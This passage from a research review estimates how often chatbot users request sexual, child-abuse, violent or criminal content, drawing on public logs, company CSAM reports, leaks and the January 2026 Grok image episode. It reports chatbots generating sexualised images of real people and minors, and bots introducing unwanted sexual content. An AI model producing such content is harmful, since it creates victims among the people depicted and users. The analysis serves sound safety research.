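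Excluding some accounts and conversations lowers the company figures further. For Signals, OpenAI leaves out users who say they are under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts closed by the company or the user. Each exclusion has a good reason, usually privacy, but people have the most cause to delete conversations or opt out when what they wrote is embarrassing, and bans remove some of the people who made the worst requests. OpenAI does not report how many messages these rules remove, so the size of the effect is unknown.

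### Differences between platforms

With shared links, researchers can use the same tools to compare several chatbots. The first column of figures below shows the share of whole conversations in *sharetrawl* that language models flagged. The other three columns come from ShareChat and count single user turns or replies.

| Chatbot | Conversations, *sharetrawl* | User turns, OpenAI's classifier | User turns, Detoxify | Replies, OpenAI's classifier |
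| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 10.37% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Claude | 7.31% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| ChatGPT | 4.13% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemini | 3.49% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 2.28% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.8% |

Perplexity has the lowest share in every column. It is a search product, and 63.3 per cent of the requests in its ShareChat conversations are for information. Grok has the highest share in three of the four columns, and OpenAI's classifier flagged Grok's replies more often than its users' messages.

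The order of the other services depends on the classifier. Claude's users have the highest flagged share under Detoxify and the second lowest under OpenAI's classifier. Both rankings are based on only 946 conversations. The *sharetrawl* collection has 7,847 Claude conversations and adds four chatbots, with flagged shares of 9.20 per cent for Kimi, 8.73 for DeepSeek, 4.97 for Qwen and 4.05 for Manus. Kimi's figure is based on 91 flagged conversations out of 989, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so its share could be equal to Grok's.

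Grok accounts for a third of the scored conversations in *sharetrawl* and 55 per cent of the flagged ones. Without it, the overall flagged share would fall from 6.15 to 4.08 per cent. This doesn't show that Grok's users want more sexual or violent content, because the documentation doesn't break down the flags by category for each chatbot. Most flags in *sharetrawl* include misinformation, and Grok is built into the social network X, where people argue about the news. The collection periods also differ, with Grok's ShareChat conversations beginning in December 2024 and ChatGPT's in May 2023.

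### Do chatbots mirror toxic users?

Yan and colleagues tested whether toxic messages and toxic replies tend to occur in the same conversations. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and those of the replies. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two averages, which measures how closely the conversations' rankings on one match their rankings on the other. A value of 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Across the five chatbots, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 using Detoxify's scores and from 0.45 to 0.63 using those from OpenAI's classifier.

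Yan and colleagues conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies. This is probably part of the explanation, but the correlation would look the same if crude replies provoked users, because an average doesn't show the order of messages. A shared topic would also produce it. When a historian asks about a massacre, both the question and the answer contain violent words. Similarly, when a user pastes in an abusive email and the chatbot's summary quotes it, both messages contain abusive language.

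Ranks also don't show how large the scores are. Most conversations in ShareChat contain nothing flagged, so much of the correlation may come from small differences between very low scores. Selection could also contribute to the correlation if people are more likely to share a rude exchange when the chatbot joined in than when it refused.

Chu and colleagues kept the order of messages and found that the bots' scores rose with the score of the user's preceding message, most clearly for sexual content. This is better evidence of mirroring, but it comes from posted screenshots of older companion apps, and both scores may have risen because of the topic. An experiment could settle whether bots mirror users by sending the same chatbot the same request in polite and abusive wording and comparing the replies.

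### Which log suits which question

The best source for a behavior's share of ordinary use is a random sample from the company, provided the researchers had a category for that behavior. Anthropic's study of Claude had one for sexual role-play, but OpenAI's study of ChatGPT did not. A random sample is less useful for studying heavy users, because it contains few of them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) therefore applied classifiers to all conversations from a group of power users and to a random sample from other users.

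The gateway logs are useful for testing a classifier on real requests, donated histories for studying one person over time, and shared links for studying current products whose companies publish nothing. For companion apps, the Reddit screenshots show what can go wrong, but the donated chats in *The Rise of AI Companions* are a better guide to everyday use. Their topics include fantasy adventures and users' emotional struggles as well as romance.

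Only the companies can say how many messages a share represents. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 0.4 per cent of that is 72 million. Most of those will be harmless games, but if even a tiny fraction of the total were harmful, there would be more harmful messages than people could review. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the small group at OpenAI that reads disturbing conversations cannot keep up.

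## How much of the demand is sexual, and who does the asking?

Sexual content makes up most of what moderation classifiers flag in the gateway logs. In the first WildChat release, Zhao and colleagues found it in 88.51 per cent of the user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found it in 33,968 of the 54,427 flagged conversations. But a few heavy users write most of the fiction in WildChat, including much of its erotica, so the number of sexual requests is a poor measure of how many people make them.

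| Log | Unit | Sexual share of flagged | Sexual share of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat, first release | User turn | 88.5% | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversation | 62.4% | 3.4% |
| *sharetrawl* | Conversation | 12.8% | 0.8% |

Harassment came second in LMSYS-Chat-1M, at 39 per cent of flagged conversations, and violence third, at 17 per cent. (A conversation can fall into several categories.) In WildChat, sexual content stands out less under Detoxify than under OpenAI's classifier. Detoxify's rates were 4.81 per cent for sexually explicit text, 2.95 per cent for obscene language and 2.80 per cent for insults.

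In *sharetrawl*, only 1,921 of the 14,998 flagged conversations are labelled sexual, partly because misinformation inflates the flagged total. But the sexual share of all its conversations is also less than a quarter of the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure. Public sharing probably explains much of that gap, since people have little reason to create a public link to an erotic story they want to read privately. The labelling may also lower the figure, because the language models score conversations for harm and may not flag ordinary erotica.

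Sorting messages by topic gives a higher sexual share than counting flags. Zheng and colleagues took user messages from 100,000 English conversations, dropped the very short and very long ones, and used a program to sort the rest into 20 groups of similar text. GPT-4 then described each group from its 100 most typical messages. Three groups covered unsafe topics. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* lists them as erotic storytelling, sexual fantasies and role-play, and toxic behaviour across different identities. Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics* gives their shares as 5.71, 3.91 and 2.66 per cent.

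The two sexual groups add up to 9.6 per cent, nearly three times the 3.4 per cent of conversations that OpenAI's classifier flagged as sexual. Part of the gap could come from the classifier's low recall, or from long role-plays, which contribute many messages but count as one conversation. The grouping is also crude, because the program had to put every message into one of 20 groups, so an innocent love story could end up in one of the sexual groups.

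### Most explicit requests are for fiction

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined the 573,453 English conversations in the first WildChat release. They used a language model to classify up to the first three exchanges of each conversation by whether the user wanted fiction, including role-play and fan fiction, and whether the request was sexually explicit. The model labelled 195,271 conversations (34 per cent) as fiction, and 27 per cent of those as explicit.

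The model labelled 57,724 of all the English conversations, or 10 per cent, as explicit. About nine in ten of these (52,231) were fiction, meaning a story or an invented scene. The model probably undercounted explicit conversations. In a check on 300 conversations, it caught 69 per cent of the explicit requests, and 84 per cent of those it flagged were in fact explicit. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the share to about 12 per cent.

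The share of fiction depends on how it is defined. Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that the Washington Post sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries and classed 21 per cent as creative writing and role-play. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference from Gupta and colleagues' figure of 34 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately broad definition that included "what if" questions about existing characters.

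Deshmukh and colleagues give figures from the enlarged WildChat that lead to a lower estimate of fiction's part in explicit requests. Their explicit shares, 43.5 per cent of story prompts and 8.5 per cent of all English prompts of at least 20 words, translate into these numbers of explicit prompts:

- stories: 0.435 × 275,635 ≈ 119,900
- all prompts: 0.085 × 2,560,447 ≈ 217,600

Stories therefore make up about 55 per cent of explicit prompts. The other 45 per cent were not necessarily practical questions about sex, because Deshmukh and colleagues told their model to exclude role-play and character descriptions from the story category. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, counted role-play as fiction. A follow-up that asks for more detail in a scene may also not be recognisable as a story request by itself.

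About a fifth of the explicit story prompts, roughly 25,200, are in WildChat's non-toxic release, where they make up 28.5 per cent of story prompts.

### How a few people can produce a large share

Gupta and colleagues found that 2 per cent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. They estimated the number of users at 10,082, so the 2 per cent would be about 200 people, averaging at least 775 fiction conversations each. Everyone else would average about four. The 80 per cent figure covers all fiction, so the figure for erotica could be higher or lower.

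The measured demand for sexual content depends on whether we count conversations or users. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Ten of them have 55 conversations each, all sexual, and the other 990 have five each, none sexual. Then 10 per cent of conversations are sexual (550 of 5,500), but only 1 per cent of users have sexual conversations.

More generally, if a fraction u of users makes all the sexual requests, and each of them has r times as many conversations as an ordinary user, all sexual, then:

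sexual share of conversations = u × r ÷ (u × r + 1 − u)

Suppose a log contains 5,500 conversations from 1,000 users, and 550 of the conversations, or 10 per cent, are sexual. Those 550 could come from 10 users who had 55 each, 11 times as many conversations as each of the other users had. They could also come from 550 users who had one each. A report that "10 per cent of conversations are sexual" fits both cases, although the share of users involved is 1 per cent in the first and 55 per cent in the second. A company planning its moderators' workload needs the share of conversations, while anyone who wants to know how common the interest is needs the share of users.

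Keeping only one conversation per user helps to show whether requests come from a few heavy users or many occasional ones. In the example with ten heavy users, it would cut the sexual share from 10 per cent to 1. If 550 people had asked once each, and everyone used the chatbot equally often, the share would stay at about 10 per cent. When Gupta and colleagues did this for fiction in WildChat, the share fell from 34 to 7.1 per cent, so most of the apparent demand for fiction came from people who returned repeatedly. The 7.1 per cent understates the share of users who ever asked for fiction, because someone who asked in only one of twenty conversations would usually not be counted as having asked.

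Rewriting inflates the number of conversations further. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped story prompts into edit trees, each containing an original prompt and its later versions. In 94.2 per cent of cases, a new version appeared in a different conversation from the version it revised, so someone who reworks one story thirty times can be counted as thirty conversations. One inferred user made 5,560 of the 24,291 trees, or 23 per cent, although the researchers may have merged several people who used near-identical prompts.

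A stricter model could also make demand look larger, because some people ask again after a refusal. The ChatGPT models behind WildChat refused about 23 per cent of explicit story prompts and 1.9 per cent of the others. Among sensitive prompts, 17 per cent of those that followed a refusal repeated the refused text within two hours, compared with 8 per cent after an answer.

Demand can also cluster on one model. Vicuna-33B, an open model, handled 3.1 per cent of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M but at least 18 per cent of those flagged as sexual. Users typed flagged text in 23 per cent of Vicuna-33B's conversations, against 3.2 per cent for the smaller Vicuna-13B. Perhaps word spread that the larger model wrote better erotica, or a few people used it heavily. Zheng and colleagues left repeated prompts in these counts, so the counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

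### What people ask for

About half of the fiction conversations in WildChat are fan fiction, which borrows characters from existing books, games or shows. Users favour familiar elements such as romance, time travel, vampires and happy endings, but they describe what they want in detail. The median opening prompt for fiction is 103 words. Gupta and colleagues quote one user who asked for two characters from the video game *Persona 4* to turn evil, listed the personality of each, and wanted new outfits for both. Readers of fan fiction already search websites by couple, mood and sexual act. With a chatbot, they can repeatedly request stories that combine all of these.

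Heavy use of a chatbot for fiction is not always mainly about sex. Some people switch between stories, while others stay with one for months. One user had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, moving between a time-travel romance, fake news articles and stories about the actor Matthew Broderick. The most prolific user started thousands of nearly identical versions of a scene in which a character from *Doki Doki Literature Club* unexpectedly goes into labour.

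Role-play is more common on platforms where users build chatbots for one another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied one such platform, FlowGPT, in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*. In May 2024 they searched for bots with an explicit-content tag and kept 376 that had at least 1,000 conversations each. About three quarters (279) played a character, and 63 wrote stories on request. The rest made images or were advertised as giving unrestricted answers. Of the characters, 41 per cent came from fantasy or internet subcultures, 23 per cent had a profession such as nurse or teacher, and 21 per cent were partners or relatives.

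The researchers asked each character what it and the user could do together. The characters proposed ordinary activities or an adventure in 38 per cent of cases, flirted in 33 per cent and suggested sex in 25 per cent. People who choose a character with an explicit tag may therefore want company or a plot as well as erotica.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, found a different pattern on Character.AI, where intimate role-play often involved a young, masculine character with power over the user, such as a boss whose assistant the user plays. They compare these set-ups to the plots of romantic fiction. They collected the descriptions of 5.76 million of the platform's chatbots and analysed 2,468, including the most popular. The descriptions show what a bot's creator intended, but not what happened in the chats or the age or sex of the people who used it.

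Sometimes the bot introduces the sexual content. Li and colleagues also had a language model label 307 conversations that FlowGPT users had made public. Users' messages contained sexual content in 47.2 per cent of the conversations, and bots' messages did in 64.2 per cent. In 22.8 per cent, only the bot's messages were sexual. With a second tool, from Google, that figure was 16.6 per cent. Some of these users probably chose the bot because they wanted erotica, so the figure is a poor measure of unwanted content.

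However, chatbots sometimes produce sexual content that users don't want. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes an analysis of more than 35,000 user reviews of the companion app Replika, conducted after reports that the app had sexually harassed users. On Reddit, Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users who complained of too much sexual content and others who complained of too little. Reviews and forum posts can't establish how often unwanted sexual content occurs, but they show that not every sexual conversation reflects user demand.

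### Is a request for erotica harmful?

Much of this activity resembles fiction that adults already read and write lawfully. A story about invented adults ordinarily hurts nobody, so asking for one is not a harmful request, though sexual content about children or real people is different. Choosing a violent or unequal plot doesn't show that the reader wants such a relationship, just as buying a mafia romance doesn't. On this view, the high sexual share of flagged text mostly reflects what moderation classifiers are built to detect.

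Repetition is not proof of a problem either. People rewatch favourite films, and Gupta and colleagues cite Karl Berglund's research on audiobooks, in which one listener played the same crime trilogy for an average of more than five hours a day. They suggest that part of the pleasure for chatbot users may be getting a slightly different ending each time.

Compulsive use is a worry about the reader more than the content. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, 42 per cent of the average user's opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. The rate rose to 69 per cent for the top 2 per cent of these users and 85 per cent for the top ten users. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who described spending a whole week generating stories and being unable to stop. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 posts about self-described addiction to chatbots, partly from a forum devoted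 to the subject and partly by keyword search. The posts show that some people experience their use as addiction, but they cannot be used to estimate how many because they were selected for that subject.

Researchers can't distinguish compulsion from enthusiasm using logs alone, because compulsion involves distress or a loss of control that the user may never mention. Users may also send near-identical prompts because they are dissatisfied with the replies. The most prolific WildChat user often restarted the same scene, then eventually built part of a reply into the next version, which suggests that the user finally liked that reply. Timestamps could show sessions that run through the night, but researchers would still have to ask the person whether that was a problem.

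Most people who asked WildChat for fiction did so only a few times, which looks more like curiosity than compulsion. But a small group sent most of the requests, and any compulsive users would probably be in that group. Erotica could therefore be harmless for nearly everyone who asks for it and still be a problem for some of those who ask most often.

Isolation is harder to study from logs. Gupta and colleagues describe a possible "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs and reads a story without anyone else taking part. They argue that fiction ordinarily brings a reader into contact with an author's mind, and that shared stories give people something to talk about. A story made for one person may do neither. But they acknowledge that friends may have written some of these prompts together, or that users may have posted the results on fan sites. WildChat has no data on users' lives outside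 the chat. Even if heavy users turned out to be lonely, researchers would still need to find out whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people were more likely to seek one out.

The idea that users drift towards worse content is easier to test. Deshmukh and colleagues compared explicit and non-explicit edit trees by the same users, counting only trees of at least five prompts, and found that the explicit trees were 1.78 times as large. When they left out trees with refusals, the ratio was still 1.54, so repeated attempts after a refusal don't fully explain the difference. Explicit prompts also appeared in 42 per cent of trees with five to nine prompts and 76 per cent of trees with fifty or more. Part of that increase occurs because a larger tree has more chances to contain an explicit prompt.

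People thus seem to work longer on explicit stories, but their prompts don't necessarily become more extreme as they revise. Deshmukh and colleagues compared how distinctive the vocabulary was in the first and most heavily revised prompts of 600 trees and found no change. Scoring the same pairs for sexual violence or degradation would directly test whether prompts become more extreme within a story. To test whether they become more extreme over months, researchers would have to follow the same users from one story to the next.

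## How often do sexual requests involve children or real people?

No published source gives a reliable figure for the share of sexual requests that involve children or real people. Unlike erotica about invented adults, sexual images of children are illegal, and sexual images of real people made without their consent have identifiable victims. The evidence consists of companies' reports of suspected child abuse material, a few leaks, and counts of images the chatbot Grok posted on the social network X around January 2026. By one estimate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children.

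### Why public logs can't show it

Teams remove this material before they publish chat logs. The WildChat team withheld 60,854 flagged conversations, 1.3 per cent of everything it collected. A few prolific users or scripts may have produced many of these, and some flags are probably wrong. Outsiders can't check because the team has not released the text.

*sharetrawl* runs an automatic child-safety screen before every publication. The screen withholds a conversation even if the classifier refuses to judge it or the check doesn't finish. The separate label file keeps the scores for child exploitation entries but omits the links to their conversations, so outsiders can't check those entries either.

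Sexual requests involving real people are hard to count for a different reason. A classifier can't determine whether "Anna" in a sexual story is a fictional character or the user's classmate.

The law also limits research. As OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains, US law bans anyone from possessing or creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so developers may not test their models with it, even in simulated form. Researchers therefore can't hand-label a test set for CSAM the way Lin and colleagues did for ToxicChat.

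### What one company report stands for

US companies must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. The duty begins when a company becomes aware of the material, so a company that searches harder will report more.

The newest OpenAI figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page, and the oldest come from a WIRED article, *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Anthropic publishes its counts twice a year. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for Grok's developer, xAI, gave the company's figures in a letter to the US Senate.

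| Company | Period | Number | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | January to June 2024 | 947 | Reports |
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | 75,027 | Reports |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | Reports |
| Anthropic | January to June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content |
| Anthropic | July to December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports |
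| xAI | 2025 | Over 135,000 | Reports |
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 | Reports |

A report is not a person. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same file, and it counts follow-up reports separately. At xAI, the average reported user may account for nearly five reports. By January 2026 the company had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users with fuller details, and Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* describes this as a resubmission of all past reports. Dividing 135,000 reports by 28,255 users gives 4.8. (Fernández does not explain whether the 2026 total counts the resubmitted reports again.)

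A report can concern an uploaded file rather than a request, and OpenAI reports both requests for CSAM and uploads of it. At Anthropic, 12,614 of the 15,079 reports came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known CSAM. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Anthropic's figure therefore mostly counts files that users already had. Learning what they wanted the chatbot to do with those files would require the chat logs.

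More reports don't have to mean more demand. The WIRED article points out that increases can reflect changes in a platform's automated moderation or in its criteria for reporting. The number of reports is roughly a product of four things:

reports = users × cases per user × share of cases detected × reports per detected case

OpenAI's reports rose by 69 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the number of users had grown by 30 per cent and OpenAI had detected 78 per cent of cases instead of 60 per cent, reports would have risen by the same amount (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69) with no change in the average user's behaviour. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that modest increases in users and detection could account for the whole rise. The 79-fold rise of the year before is very hard to explain without a change in detection or reporting.

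### How 1.5 million reports shrink

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the national CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and did not involve chatbot users. Amazon had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models, and reported every match. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon found that only 4,376 of 1,098,047 (0.4 per cent) were CSAM.

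The reporting form gave companies only one box to tick, "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for known images in training data, written requests, uploads and newly generated images. Journalists and politicians had spent six months treating Amazon's reports as a flood of AI-made abuse images. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, was still asking NCMEC in June of that year to define "generative AI nexus".

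NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a more useful figure of 182,000 reports about people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. This appears to combine three of the categories on NCMEC's other page:

- about 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing it
- about 30,000 reports of attempts that combined an uploaded file with written instructions
- about 145,000 reports of people using AI on an existing abuse file, with no written instructions in the report

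Four fifths of the 182,000 reports therefore contain no text showing what the user asked for. A further 133,000 gave too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. The category that includes exploitation through chat has only about 3,000 reports. Written requests could still be common, because companies can automatically match known images but can't detect written role-play that way.

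### What leaked prompts add

Leaks can show requests that no company reported. UpGuard (2025), a security company, examined servers that use llama.cpp, free software for running open models. In March 2025 about 400 such servers were open to the internet, and 117 let any visitor read the latest prompt. Most of those 117 held a test question or nothing, but three held long erotic role-plays.

UpGuard copied the prompts from two of those three once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages. It counted messages that began with the same 100 characters as one scenario, which gave 108 scenarios. Five of these (4.6 per cent) involved children, all of them fictional.

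If the 108 were a random sample of such role-plays, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 2 to 10 per cent. But they came from two badly secured servers, and one user could have written all five. These are also counts of scenarios, not requests, and the busiest scenario had 150 messages in a day.

The 2024 breach of the companion site Muah.ai was far larger, but the published descriptions of it can't be turned into a percentage of requests that involved children. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* lists 1.9 million email addresses along with image prompts, many of which it describes as involving child exploitation. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* also reported that many users were trying to create such material, and Hunt, in *Weekly update 421*, called the volume of requests "enormous". These descriptions establish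 that the demand existed on that site, but the 1.9 million addresses include people who never requested such material.

heise online's *Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai* reports that a later leak, from that platform, included about 106,300 accounts and users' prompts. If the records link each prompt to an account, they could show how many users make such requests, which reports to NCMEC can't. To find out, researchers would have to go through stolen private records, some of which might be illegal to hold.

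### The Grok images of January 2026

In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok's public account would alter photographs of real people on request and post the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest jumped after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared Grok images of this kind.

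Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised, and all three counted outputs:

| Study | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

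The results are more similar than they first appear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire presented as women. They appeared in about 43 per cent of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used a broad definition that included anyone in swimwear or underwear. It did not check whether the people were real or had consented, so its figure of 3 million images is not a count of victims.

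The estimates for children differ for a similar reason. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate age and found that 2 per cent of images, sexualised or not, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The CCDH counted only sexualised images of children and found 101 in its sample of 20,000, or 0.5 per cent.

The CCDH estimated a total by scaling that count to all of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made, a figure given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each image in the sample represents 230 images, so 101 becomes about 23,200.

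Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A count of 101 has a standard error of about √101, or 10, so another random sample could easily have contained between 81 and 121 such images. Multiplying those counts by 230 gives a range of 18,700 to 27,800 images.

The AI-assisted labelling adds further error, and rare categories are sensitive to it. If the tool wrongly flagged only 3 in every 2,000 of the other images, it would account for 30 of the 101 flags. A manual check of the 101 would catch those mistakes, but not any images the tool missed. The last line of the table gives the results if 30 per cent of the flags were wrong, or if the tool missed 30 per cent of the real cases.

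| Source of error included | Estimated images of children |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23,200 |
| Sampling | 18,700 to 27,800 |
| Sampling and labelling | 13,100 to 39,700 |

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images of all kinds has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The choice of definition affects the estimate far more. The newspaper, using a narrower definition, estimated 1.8 million images of women.

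These counts are a weaker measure of how many people wanted such images. One user could have made hundreds, and refused requests produced no image to count. People's tastes can't have changed enough in nine days to explain the fourteenfold jump in images of all kinds. More likely, many users tried something that had become free, easy and visible. The totals also exclude images people made privately on Grok's own app and website.

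On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. The following week it barred users from asking its Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing, and declared "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed sexual content. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the Grok platform.

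### Why the counts can't be added together

Adding reports to image counts doesn't show how many people make these requests. If a man uploaded the same illegal file to ChatGPT twice, then asked Grok for a sexualised picture of a neighbour and received four versions, the companies' logs would contain three requests from two accounts. OpenAI might file two reports, and an image count would include four outputs, so one man would add six to the combined total. NCMEC's total already includes the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish separately, so adding them to it would count them twice.

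These numbers don't measure how many people were hurt. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum because many children in such images will never be identified.

### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and Grok's developer. They allege that executives allowed sexual deepfakes, including CSAM, in order to win market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Virginia alleges in its complaint that the weak safeguards were a deliberate feature. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes X's long public statement in reply and an earlier suit by three teenagers in Tennessee.

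A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December. The European Commission has been investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of those it has. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it published an update on its Grok investigation.

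The US reporting system is also changing after a Senate inquiry into eight companies, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the improvements. xAI now includes the user's image prompt in its reports when there is one, and Amazon has people check matches from the public web before it reports them. The number of AI-linked reports could therefore fall by a million in 2026 even if more users ask for illegal images.

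## How common are requests for violence, hatred and help with crime?

Automatic labelling finds violence in 21 to 95 of every 10,000 conversations in the public logs. Only the newer log has a label for illicit activity, which applies to 45 of every 10,000 conversations. Much of the violence is probably fiction. Nobody has measured how many of these requests are serious, but even a tiny fraction could mean many serious requests a week on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

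The table gives the number of conversations, with the rate per 10,000 in brackets. Zheng and colleagues reported the older figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M in 2023, and the newer ones come from the 243,997 labelled conversations in *sharetrawl*.

| Label | LMSYS-Chat-1M | *sharetrawl* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | 9,499 (95) | 503 (21) |
| Harassment | 21,167 (212) | Mostly combined with hate |
| Hate | 3,591 (36) | Combined with harassment |
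| Hate or harassment | No combined label | 2,424 (99) |
| Self-harm | 863 (8.6) | 783 (32) |
| Illicit activity | No such label | 1,099 (45) |
| Cyber | No such label | 483 (20) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | No such label | 326 (13) |

A conversation can carry several labels, so the rows can't be added up. The 2023 classifier had five categories (the fifth was sexual content), and none covered crime, hacking or weapons, so a polite request for help with a burglary could go unflagged. The LMSYS-Chat-1M rate for hate and harassment together is between 212 and 248 per 10,000, depending on how much the two labels overlap, which is at least twice the main *sharetrawl* figure. Neither log separates harassment of people from insults aimed at the chatbot.

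Labels with the same name measure different things in the two logs. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a conversation counts as violent if either side sends one violent message. In *sharetrawl*, it counts only if a model that reads the whole conversation scores it as harmful. A battle scene in a fantasy story could therefore count in the first log but not in the second, which may explain much of the drop from 95 to 21. Self-harm rises instead, perhaps because a model that reads the whole conversation detects despair that a scorer of single messages misses. People may also be more likely to publish a chat in which the bot responded badly to self-harm. With so many differences, the two logs can't show whether demand rose or fell between 2023 and 2026.

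The 2023 rates are probably too low. Zheng and colleagues hand-labelled a small set of messages, most of them toxic ones that OpenAI's classifier had missed. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the next version of the classifier scored only 0.36 out of 1 on this set, while GPT-4 scored 0.71.

The newer labels have a different weakness because the *sharetrawl* documentation does not define them. The chemical and biological label might cover a false rumour about a laboratory virus as well as a request for instructions. This is plausible because most flagged conversations in that collection also carry the misinformation label.

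### Violent stories and violent plans

Violent content in the 2023 log was often also sexual. Zheng and colleagues broke down the flagged replies of several models, including Vicuna-33B, the open model that attracted so many sexual requests. The classifier flagged Vicuna-33B's replies in 6,721 conversations, 6,279 of them for sexual content and 1,237 for violence. Those two counts add up to 7,516, so at least 795 conversations were flagged for both. At least 64 per cent of this model's violent conversations were therefore also sexual, which fits dark romance and role-play better than planning an attack.

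As with sexual content, the rate of violent replies varied widely between models, perhaps because of a few heavy users. Violent replies appeared in 398 of every 10,000 conversations with Vicuna-33B and in 32 of every 10,000 with the smaller Vicuna-13B.

Companion apps offer plenty of violent fiction. A New York University study by Kieserman and colleagues, summarised in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, examined 1,468 popular Character.AI characters. About 22 per cent of them, or roughly 320, contained references to violence, such as aggressive behaviour or dangerous situations. About 63 per cent were built for romance or intimacy.

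The 22 per cent is a share of the available characters, not of conversations. Users can have a nonviolent chat with a mafia boss or a violent one with a gentle character. People do use these characters, since the median one in the popular sample had 28.8 million message exchanges, but researchers would have to read the chats to estimate how much violence users want.

A novelist and someone planning a poisoning may begin with the same question, but the planner is more likely to ask for details that would work in real life, such as the correct dose, a way to get the substance, or a message to lure a particular person. A novelist's scene can work even if the dose is wrong. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar boundary, under which ChatGPT may discuss violence for factual or educational reasons but should leave out detailed operational instructions. This difference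 is an imperfect test of intent, because a planner can present the request as a story and some novelists want accurate detail.

### What pupils type at school

School logs show that children also ask about violence and crime, but not how often. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) studied 26,525 prompts from a teaching chatbot that several teachers used, and another 282 from one science class. They found questions about stabbing other students, pickpocketing a teacher and building a bomb, along with many about sex. Some pupils typed racist slurs.

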